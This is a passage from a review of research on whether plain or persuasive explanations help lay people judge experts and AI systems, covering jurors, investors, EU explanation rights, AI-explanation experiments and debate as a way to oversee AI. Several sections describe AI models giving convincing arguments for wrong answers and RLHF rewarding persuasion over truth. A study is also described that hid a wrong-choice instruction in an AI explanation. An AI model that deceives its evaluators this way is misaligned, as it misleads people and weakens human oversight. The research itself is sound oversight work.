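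A high accuracy score is therefore weak evidence that a plain-language version is free of spin. The TREC judges compared each plain sentence with the abstract, not with wider medical knowledge, so a system would have lost no marks for faithfully reproducing a spun conclusion.

### Which losses a novice could notice

None of these researchers asked novices to find the errors using only the plain text, but the examples suggest how they would fare.

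When a simplified text adds a false claim, a suspicious reader can at least look it up. One of GPT-4's summaries in the *FACTPICO* study suggested that a morphine injection could help "granny or grandpa" with arthritis pain, and many people know enough about morphine to hesitate at that. They would have less reason to doubt Llama-2's statement that the drug raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones", although the original study was only designed to test whether it did, in rats.

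Lost uncertainty is harder to detect. Someone who reads that drug X "relieves" knee pain might notice that there is no "may" and no range of figures, and ask how sure the researchers were. But some findings are well enough supported to state without hedging, and the plain text alone doesn't show whether this is one of them.

Omissions are the hardest to notice because they leave no suspicious sentence to check. For medical trials, a checklist of population, treatment, comparison group and outcome could help. A reader using it would see that "Drug X relieves knee pain" leaves out the population and the comparison group. The summary about folate would probably pass, however, because it compares people with the gene to people without it. The patient's brother also wouldn't have known from a general checklist to look for enzymes.

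Whether an omission matters also depends on what the reader wants to do. Spitale and Germani (2026) point out in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that someone deciding which papers to read may need only the direction of a result. If the same summary is later used in a treatment guideline, the missing conditions matter, and nothing in the summary shows that it was made for another purpose. Spitale and Germani present this as a prediction because nobody has yet followed an AI summary from its first use to a later one.

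### Linking plain sentences to their sources

One way to make lost details recoverable is to link each plain sentence to the passage it came from, as the TREC competition's format allows. A reader who doubts that drug X "relieves" pain could then open the original sentence and find the confidence interval and the placebo group. Links to sources may also affect how people judge AI answers.

A missing link to the original text might reveal a false addition, but many helpful explanations also have no passage to link to. *PlainQAFact* (2025) separates plain sentences that a checker can verify against the abstract from explanations that need outside information, such as a sentence saying that uric acid crystals in the joints cause gout. A sentence without a link therefore needs another source, but it isn't necessarily wrong. The people who labelled these sentences agreed only moderately about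 which ones needed outside information.

The links must also lead to passages that support the claims. Spitale and Germani propose reporting how many claims have a link, how much effort it takes to reach the relevant passage, and whether the passage supports the claim. In a test they cite, 14 models searched for sources and wrote reports. More than 94 percent of the links worked, but the sources supported only 39 to 77 percent of the sentences that cited them. A system that simplifies a single known document has an easier task and might do better.

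Links from the plain text to the original still don't expose omissions, because an omitted sentence has no plain counterpart to click on. To expose them, the original would have to be marked to show which parts the plain version dropped. A novice could then at least see that something was missing and ask an expert whether it mattered, even if the passage was too technical to follow. Marking the original would not help the brother if the system's source had never mentioned enzymes.

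## Courts, investors and data-protection law

Jurors, small investors and people refused credit by a computer all have to judge explanations from someone who knows more than they do and has a stake in the outcome. Verdicts and real money depend on their judgments, but much of the research still comes from experiments with invented cases.

### Jurors and expert witnesses

Experts testify in most American civil trials. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) cites a survey of 529 such trials, 86 percent of which had expert testimony, with an average of nearly four experts each.

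Psychologists who study persuasion think people respond to a message either by weighing its arguments or by relying on shortcuts, such as the speaker's reputation. Cooper and colleagues describe an experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) on a proposal for new university exams. When the issue mattered to listeners personally, good arguments persuaded them more than bad ones. When it didn't, their opinions depended on whether the proposal came from a prestigious commission or a high-school class. Cooper and colleagues expected difficult testimony to have a similar effect, because jurors who wanted to weigh the arguments but couldn't follow them would rely on the expert's credentials.

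To test this, they showed 54 people a one-hour video of an invented trial. In it, a man claimed that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. Both sides agreed that he had been exposed, so the only question was whether PCBs had caused the cancer. One expert testified for each side.

The plaintiff's expert used either simple language, such as "liver disease", or complex language, such as "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". The two versions were almost equally long, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged that they conveyed equivalent information. His credentials were either strong, including degrees from famous universities and 45 articles on cancer, or more modest. The defence expert always had strong credentials and used complex language.

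| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors who found for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Complex language, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Complex language, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Simple language, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Simple language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials almost doubled jurors' estimates when the expert's testimony was complex, but made no significant difference when it was simple. Cooper and colleagues concluded that jurors who could follow the testimony relied mainly on its content.

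The experiment supports only half of this conclusion. Simple language reduced the advantage of strong credentials, but the experiment didn't test whether it helps jurors weigh arguments, because the plaintiff's expert made the same arguments in every version. Testing that would require giving some jurors good arguments and others bad ones, as Petty and colleagues did. The invented case also had no correct verdict, so the experiment couldn't show whether simple testimony made jurors more accurate.

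Some results are hard to reconcile with the idea that jurors turned to content because they finally understood it. Jurors answered about 7.3 of 10 true-or-false questions correctly, and scores did not differ significantly between the simple and complex versions. Those who heard complex testimony seem to have retained its facts about as well, although the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference. When the testimony was simple, the expert with modest credentials also did slightly better than the eminent one. This may be due to chance, but Cooper and colleagues speculate that jurors expect an eminent scientist to be hard to follow and react badly when he isn't, which would mean that credentials still influenced them.

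The eminent expert was also significantly more persuasive when using complex language than simple language, which is the opposite of the easiness effect. This may be because difficult words sound more convincing from someone with an impressive title.

The study had only 12 to 16 jurors per version, and one of its statistics looks wrong. Cooper and colleagues report that the difference between 91 and 64 percent was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). But given the group sizes, those percentages correspond to about 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16, and the same test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.18. The jurors' estimates of the chance that PCBs caused the illness are better evidence. The versions may also have differed in more than wording. In the sample passages, the simple version says PCBs caused liver disease in humans as well as animals, but the complex version mentions only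 rats, mice and monkeys, which matters because the trial was about a man's illness.

Even if simple testimony does lead jurors to rely less on an expert's credentials and more on what the expert says, their verdicts may not improve. Credentials are some evidence of whether to believe an expert, and a juror who ignores them and trusts his own view of the toxicology could do worse. But credentials are a weaker guide in court than elsewhere, because each side can look for a well-qualified expert who supports its case.

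According to the US National Science Foundation, which funded later research on jurors, whether an expert was paid and what credentials they had both strongly affected how jurors saw them. Both effects were stronger when the testimony was complex.

Talking to other jurors may help people understand technical evidence. *Science in the Jury Box* looked at evidence from mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers. It reports that some jurors misunderstood what this evidence was and how it bore on the trial, but that comprehension was higher after deliberation. Cooper and colleagues' jurors gave their verdicts without any discussion.

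Valerie Hans, a law professor at Cornell, recommends tutorials and better presentation of scientific evidence. She also recommends letting jurors take notes, ask questions and discuss the case during the trial. Jurors' questions could bring out facts the expert omitted, which plain wording cannot do.

### Investors and plain English

In 1998 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring plain English in parts of a prospectus, the document a company gives to people who might buy its shares or bonds. Companies must write the cover pages, the summary and the section on risks in short sentences and everyday words, using the active voice and avoiding legal jargon and multiple negatives. Other securities laws deal with whether the contents are true.

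The SEC hoped that plain English would make disclosures more informative as well as easier to read. In *Processing Fluency and Investors' Reactions to Disclosure Readability*, Rennekamp (2012) found that small investors reacted more strongly to more readable disclosures, raising their valuations more after good news and lowering them more after bad news. The usual explanation is that easy-to-read text feels more reliable, so people give it more weight.

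Rennekamp's result doesn't show whether investors' stronger reactions brought them closer to the right price. Suppose that accurate good news raises the value of a share from $10 to $11. An investor who reads a dense announcement might value the share at $10.50, and one who reads a plain version might value it at $11.50. The second investor has reacted three times as strongly, but both are off by 50 cents. If the news had raised the share's value to $12, the second investor's estimate would have been closer.

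The investors distinguished good news from bad more sharply when the disclosure was readable, which is useful if the news is true. That doesn't mean they were better at telling honest disclosures from misleading ones. If readable text seems more reliable regardless of its content, a company that exaggerates its profits in plain English will probably get a stronger reaction too.

Readable disclosures may also make investors pay less attention to what others say about a company. Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp, in *Disclosure Readability and the Sensitivity of Investors' Valuation Judgments to Outside Information*, found that outside information may influence investors more when a company's disclosure is hard to read. They warn that investors might rely too much on readable disclosures. This resembles the finding that readers of easy science texts feel less need to consult an expert.

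The same research suggests that companies can benefit from reporting bad news plainly. In the University of Iowa's *Study finds clearly written financial statements are good for both investors and managers*, Asay advises companies to do this because it helps them control their message. Investors who struggle with a company's account may turn to analysts and journalists, who could be harsher.

*Determinants and Consequences of Earnings Disclosure Readability*, a dissertation on companies' earnings disclosures from 1997 to 2007, found that announcements became harder to read as earnings fell. Managers may have been trying to hide bad news, but losses can also be harder to explain than profits. Either way, investors who treat clarity as a sign of reliability will tend to give good news more weight than bad.

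### The right to an explanation in EU law

When companies explain what they do with personal data, Article 12 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to do so in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, "using clear and plain language". Under Article 15, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 lets them contest such a decision and have a human review it.

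*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its ruling in case C-203/22, describes an Austrian dispute that tested what this information must include. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court decided that the agency had not adequately explained the assessment. Another Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU court what the agency must do.

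The EU court ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might help to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a company might tell her that it would have approved the contract if not for her unpaid bills.

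The court also ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot set a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access.

The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Under the current text of *Article 86*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, grading students and assessing creditworthiness, but only where no other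 EU law already provides the same right.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little practical effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems but not Article 86. The postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk, and they will not apply to the uses covered by Article 86 until 2 December 2027.

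According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the amended Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Taken literally, this could mean that Article 86 does not apply to many existing systems. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have limited effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. Article 86 could still help people when a human makes the final decision using an AI system, since the GDPR right mainly concerns automated decisions.

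### Contesting a decision and checking an answer

These laws exist to help people defend their rights. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, argues that an explanation should let people recognise a possible violation and decide whether to complain. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who points out that someone with a right to correct errors needs to see them, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors the decision used.

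An explanation can serve this purpose without helping anyone judge whether the decision was accurate. Suppose a credit agency tells a customer that it counted two unpaid bills and three changes of address against her. If she has paid the bills, she can spot the mistake and prove it with a bank statement. She knows more about her own bills than the agency does, so she is hardly a novice on that question. But the explanation doesn't help her judge whether people who move often are less likely to pay. For that she would need data on many other customers, and probably a statistician's help.

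The patient's brother faces a problem more like judging the effect of moving house. He could correct the system if it had the patient's age wrong, but he doesn't know enough medicine to notice the missing enzymes. A plain explanation is most useful for checking facts that the reader already knows.

A successful challenge also doesn't mean the original prediction was wrong. A lender may have to reverse an accurate assessment if it was based on information the lender wasn't legally allowed to use. A lender can also follow every rule and still refuse someone who would have paid on time.

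The customer also can't easily tell whether the explanation is accurate. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *CK contre Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) includes verifying the accuracy of the information provided in the summary of issues at the head of the judgment. The duty to describe the procedure "actually applied" forbids an invented account, but someone needs access to the system to enforce it. The explanations that AI models give for their answers are similarly hard to check.

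The court's suggestion about different data might also be useful for AI answers. If the brother asked what would change the advice to avoid fat, a system with the relevant information might mention enzyme treatment. However, the legal sources contain no evidence that such questions help people catch wrong answers.

### How far these settings resemble AI oversight

In courts, markets and credit decisions, as in AI oversight, a lay person evaluates an explanation from someone with an interest in the result. A paid expert wants the jury to believe him, a company wants investors to buy its shares, and an AI developer wants people to keep using its product.

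The main difference between these settings and RLHF is how much feedback there is and how directly it concerns the explanation. Lawyers may hire witnesses who have persuaded juries before, and companies can watch how investors respond to their announcements. But they have relatively few cases to learn from, and many things besides the explanation affect each outcome. RLHF uses far more judgments, and each one is about the output itself. If raters prefer answers that are easy to follow, even when they are wrong, training can carry that preference into the model's later answers to everyone.

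Courts and markets also have safeguards that an ordinary chatbot conversation lacks. A witness testifies under oath and may face an opposing expert, and investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. The brother has only the system's explanation unless he consults other sources.

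## Experiments in which an AI system explains its own answer

In several recent experiments, people judging AI answers were in much the same position as the patient's brother. They could not easily work out the answer themselves and often had only a one-sided explanation to rely on. The researchers knew which answers were wrong, so they could separately count how often people accepted right and wrong answers.

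### Difficult science problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, took problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus of 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were 25 people in each of five groups, which saw one of the following:

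- the answer alone
- the answer and the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it produces while working on a problem
- the answer and a short summary of the trace
- the answer and an argument that it was right
- the answer and arguments both for and against it

A second model wrote the arguments afterwards, so they don't show how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer. In the last group, a single model argued both sides, unlike in debate, where two systems oppose each other.

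One problem was to find the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2. The model's answer, π²/4 − 2, was right. The argument for it replaces x with −x and adds the two versions together, which removes the eˣ and leaves a standard calculus exercise. The argument against it lists mistakes someone might make, such as a sign error that would give π²/4 + 2. It doesn't show that the model made any of them, but a reader who can't do the calculation may not be able to tell how seriously to take the list.

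| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

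(The last column comes from a separate table in the paper and differs by up to 1.3 points from what the first two columns imply.)

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An argument that only persuaded people would have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, but the one-sided argument raised it by 13.6 points for right answers and 3.8 for wrong ones. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, and people who saw it judged answers correctly as often as people who saw the two-sided explanation. People who read the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone.

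The paper's main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But in their table, false trust was highest for the answer alone, at 47.3 percent, followed by 43.9 percent for the one-sided argument, 41.9 percent for the trace and 40.9 percent for the two-sided explanation. They suggest that people who saw only the answer did badly because they had no other information to judge it by.

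The groups are too small to settle which explanation was best, since each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgments. People accepted wrong answers 7.3 percentage points less often with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone, but the margin of error is about 14 points either way, even if the judgments are treated as independent. It is clearer that no explanation made people reliable, since even the best groups judged only about 60 percent of answers correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

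### People who could not solve the problem at all

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table shows the percentage of answers they then judged correctly.

| | Knew the answer at once | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0 | 47.4 | 46.7 |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6 | 61.7 | 58.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
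| Argument for | 76.9 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5 | 64.0 | 56.7 |

The last column is closest to a novice evaluator's situation. There, people judged barely better than chance with the one-sided argument, and slightly better with the trace than with the two-sided explanation. These subgroups are even smaller, so the order could easily change in a larger study. But a one-sided argument may be least useful to the people who depend on it most, since finding the weak step in an argument takes a little knowledge of the subject.

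Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0 percent of the one-sided arguments and 56.5 percent of the traces, although only the traces came from the model that had given the answer. Training a model on human approval would presumably favour the one-sided arguments.

People seem to have treated a trace they could follow as a sign that the answer was right. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they did not, they accepted only 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly. A confusing trace may have worked as a warning, much as jargon can remind readers that they lack expertise. With the summaries, people were also much more likely to reject an answer when the explanation hadn't helped them, but they judged about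 equally well either way (58.3 percent correct, against 57.0). Condensing the trace may have removed some of the warning. However, people decided for themselves which explanations were helpful, so the answers in the two categories may have differed in other ways.

### Sources and contradictions

A larger experiment shows more clearly what an explanation adds to an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI assistant called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer appeared either alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people's final answer agreed with Theta's.

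| | Theta right | Theta wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so participants who saw only the AI's answer agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 percent, almost as high as when people saw only the answer.

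Explanations also made people less inclined to look further. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65.3 percent of people who saw no explanation wrote a follow-up question, compared with 27.6 percent of those who saw one. Average confidence was 4.92 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 5.47 with one. The same effect could stop the brother from asking whether the missing digestive juices come in a pill.

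Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links in this experiment also led to real, relevant pages, whereas AI systems often cite pages that don't support their claims.

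Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent of the time when it didn't. Contradictions therefore helped people reject wrong answers, but most people still accepted them. Kim and colleagues hadn't planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have been easier in other ways.

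Kim and colleagues point out that their explanations were short and required no specialised knowledge, and that people might miss a contradiction in a longer or more technical text. Plain wording could therefore help people notice contradictions, although the experiment did not test this. It would help the brother less, because the advice about fat contains no contradiction.

Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled from each square to the next. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until they saw the mistake from the sources.

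Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested prompts, including "Explain like I'm five," requests for sources, and challenges to the answer. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. These figures combine all the prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of asking for a simpler explanation.

### Reasons for a wrong verdict

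People can also ask an AI system whether something they have read is true. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, had 589 people rate their belief in 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), before and after seeing an AI verdict. Some people saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", and others also saw a reason. The researchers had the model GPT-3 complete the sentences "This is true because" and "This is false because", which gave them a right and a wrong explanation for every headline. The published regression coefficients imply these average ratings after the verdict:

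| | True headlines | False headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict alone | 3.62 | 1.68 | 1.94 |
| Right verdict with a reason | 3.77 | 1.61 | 2.16 |
| Wrong verdict alone | 2.61 | 2.39 | 0.22 |
| Wrong verdict with a reason | 2.36 | 2.64 | −0.28 |

Giving reasons strengthened the verdict's effect whether the verdict was right or wrong. After a wrong verdict with a reason, people believed the false headlines slightly more than the true ones. Reasons did more harm when the verdict was wrong (0.50 points) than good when it was right (0.22 points). On these figures, giving reasons would widen the average gap in belief between true and false headlines only if the system's verdicts were right more than about 69 percent of the time. Many AI systems are more accurate than that on everyday questions, but the study used GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models. Current models'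 reasons for a wrong verdict would probably be harder to fault.

The result was different for trivia. When another 610 people rated trivia statements, a wrong verdict alone made them believe the false statements more than the true ones (3.48 against 2.43). Adding a reason made no significant difference. People may have had less basis for judging trivia than news, and so followed the verdict with or without a reason. If so, someone who knows as little about the pancreas as the brother does might accept the advice about fat without any explanation.

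Danry and colleagues also checked whether each verdict would follow from the reason given for it if that reason were true. Wrong verdicts that would not follow raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than those that would, evidently because some readers noticed the faulty reasoning.

People who said they knew more about a false headline's topic were swayed slightly more by incorrect explanations, as one might expect if some of them overestimated their understanding.

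### Tone, length and inattention

An explanation can be persuasive without being easier to read. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. They saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70 percent of the time, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The three styles were similar in length and reading level.

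Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly change how many of their decisions were right. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive styles may also have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been correct, so they could discover that the AI made mistakes. People who ask a chatbot for advice seldom get such feedback.

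An explained answer is also longer than an answer alone, and Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that length by itself may account for part of the confidence an explanation adds. Kim and colleagues compared a one-sentence answer with a full paragraph, and Palod and colleagues compared a bare answer with up to 500 words of argument. Neither experiment included a group that read an equally long text without reasons.

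People also don't always read the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's advice, and then made a final choice. In 44.8 percent of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the advice. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation, and 87 percent of the people who had the chance to read it missed it.

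The AI had agreed with the participant's first choice in all of those cases. In general, people spent about half as long on advice that matched what they already thought. The advice about fat matches what the brother already believes, so he may barely read the explanation, however plain it is.

The advice still helped on average, raising people's accuracy from 65.5 to 72.3 percent. But the AI's own accuracy was about 73 percent, so people could have done as well by always following it. Those with no experience of AI who saw explanations as text hardly distinguished good advice from bad. In this group, 76.7 percent switched when the AI correctly disagreed with them, and 73.3 percent switched when it was wrong.

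### Explanations that help people find mistakes

The most encouraging recent result comes from changing the layout of an explanation. In *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 204 people solved reasoning puzzles, first alone and then with an AI explanation. Each person saw 15 explanations, five of which argued for a wrong answer. Some read the explanations as text with headings and bullet points. Others saw the same reasoning as a diagram, with short phrases in boxes and lines showing which statements supported or contradicted which conclusions. Hovering over a box showed the full sentence.

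The diagram helped people with verbal puzzles, such as working out when someone could have gone to the park from a list of their other activities. People who saw it followed wrong explanations 14.4 percentage points less often than people who read the text, and corrected the mistake 12.7 points more often. The benefit came from the hard questions and was concentrated among people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking. On visual puzzles, which asked people to complete a pattern of shapes, the diagram made people correct mistakes 23.3 points less often.

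People preferred the less helpful format for both kinds of puzzle. They found the diagram less satisfying on the verbal puzzles, where it helped, and more satisfying on the visual ones, where it did harm. Participants in the study of meals and fat content had likewise preferred the explanations that were less useful for catching errors. An AI company that chose the format users said they liked would have chosen the wrong one for both kinds of puzzle.

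The mistakes in these explanations were also easier to find than many mistakes in real explanations. Wang and colleagues examined 60 explanations for wrong answers before the experiment. Half drew a wrong conclusion from sound evidence, 43 percent contained false or doubtful evidence, and 17 percent left out an important condition. A careful reader could have found even the omissions, because the puzzle stated all the conditions. The brother would have to find a missing fact that appears in neither his question nor the explanation. Everyone in the experiment also saw an explanation in one of the two formats, so the experiment didn't test whether either format was better than no explanation.

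Comparing an explanation with independent evidence may help more than studying the explanation alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a fact-checking experiment in which people could consult both. The type of explanation did not affect how often they relied on wrong verdicts, but one theme of the results was cross-checking explanations against the evidence to identify the AI's errors. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that sources protected people from wrong answers better than explanations did.

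Questions may also prompt more thought than conclusions do. Danry and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI system turned its reasoning into questions for the reader. People recognised logically flawed statements better with these questions than with no feedback or with explanations from a system that was always right.

Explanations generally seem to help people with AI-assisted tasks. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a significant improvement in people's performance, although its size seemed to depend on the task, the kind of explanation and the user's expertise. But such an average can hide what happens when the AI is wrong.

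### Whether these experiments varied plainness

None of these experiments compared plain and technical explanations of both right and wrong answers. The table shows what each one varied instead.

| | What varied | Difficulty of the wording | Included wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Presence and type of explanation | Not controlled | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Presence of an explanation and of sources | Everyday wording throughout | Yes |
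| Danry and colleagues | Presence of a reason, and whether the verdict was right | Similar for right and wrong verdicts | Yes |
| Marusich and colleagues | Presence and tone of an explanation | Similar for all tones | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Text or diagram | Same full sentences, with shorter phrases in the diagram | Yes |
| Truss and colleagues | Ordinary prose added to technical charts | Made easier | No |

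The experiment by Truss and colleagues comes closest to testing a plain-language aid. They showed 128 people technical charts of how AI models had reached their decisions, with and without an explanation in ordinary prose written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust in the AI by 0.26 points on five-point scales. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most. But the researchers did not test whether people had understood the charts or whether their trust was deserved. The explanations were also added to the charts, so people had more information when they received them.

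The other experiments bear on plain language less directly. They suggest that a one-sided explanation tends to make people accept more answers, including some wrong ones, and a plain explanation can be just as one-sided as a technical one. They give conflicting hints about the effect of plainer wording. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, readers took contradictions in the text as a warning because they could understand it, which favours plain wording. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people judged better when the trace did not help them, which suggests a text can also warn readers by being hard to follow.

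A direct test would give people the same explanations in plain and technical wording, for both right and wrong answers, and count how often they accept each. The wrong explanations would need more than one kind of mistake, such as a false step (a claim that the pancreas absorbs fat into the blood) and a crucial fact left out (the existence of enzyme capsules). Plain wording might make people accept one kind more often and the other less often, so an experiment that averaged the two could find no effect.

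## Experiments in which opposing explanations are put to a judge

The patient's brother can't think of the missing enzymes himself, but a second AI system might bring them up if it were assigned to argue that the patient should keep eating fat. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a less knowledgeable judge decides which answer is right. Debate can only work if it is harder to defend a false answer than to show the judge that it is false.

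Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They assign the advisor a wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, since a model that learns from human approval may come to argue well for wrong answers without anyone telling it to.

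### Debates about stories the judge had not read

In the first experiments, opposing arguments did not help judges. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added counter-arguments. Judges were right 74.8 percent of the time when they saw only quotations from the text, and 72.2 percent when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The judges could also look through the text itself for a few minutes, so they may not have needed the arguments much.

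Michael and colleagues hid the whole text from the judge. Their debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, had read the science-fiction story and could show the judge short verified quotations from it. Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. Consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. In about half of the mistaken verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Debate didn't always bring out the evidence either, and in 46 percent of the mistaken verdicts after debate, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

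Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of story but had AI models argue. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with consultancy and 60 percent with no help. In tests with AI judges, accuracy fell when consultants were more persuasive but rose when debaters were. Researchers have since used debate to provide rewards in training, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

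Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on the verified quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story. The judges in these experiments lacked access to the text, which is different from lacking expertise. Anyone shown the relevant paragraph of a short story can understand it, but the relevant paragraph of a paper on pancreatic enzymes may not help someone who has never studied medicine.

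### Claims about COVID-19 and unfamiliar science

Two later studies used factual claims about the real world. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In each session, either two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim or one copy argued for an assigned side. The models could cite sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds.

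Judges were right 70.1 percent of the time after 448 debates, up from 63.2 percent beforehand. After 448 consultancies, they were right 60.0 percent of the time, down from 61.4 percent. A breakdown of the consultancy sessions can be used to calculate how often judges agreed with the consultant before and after hearing it.

| | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant right (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
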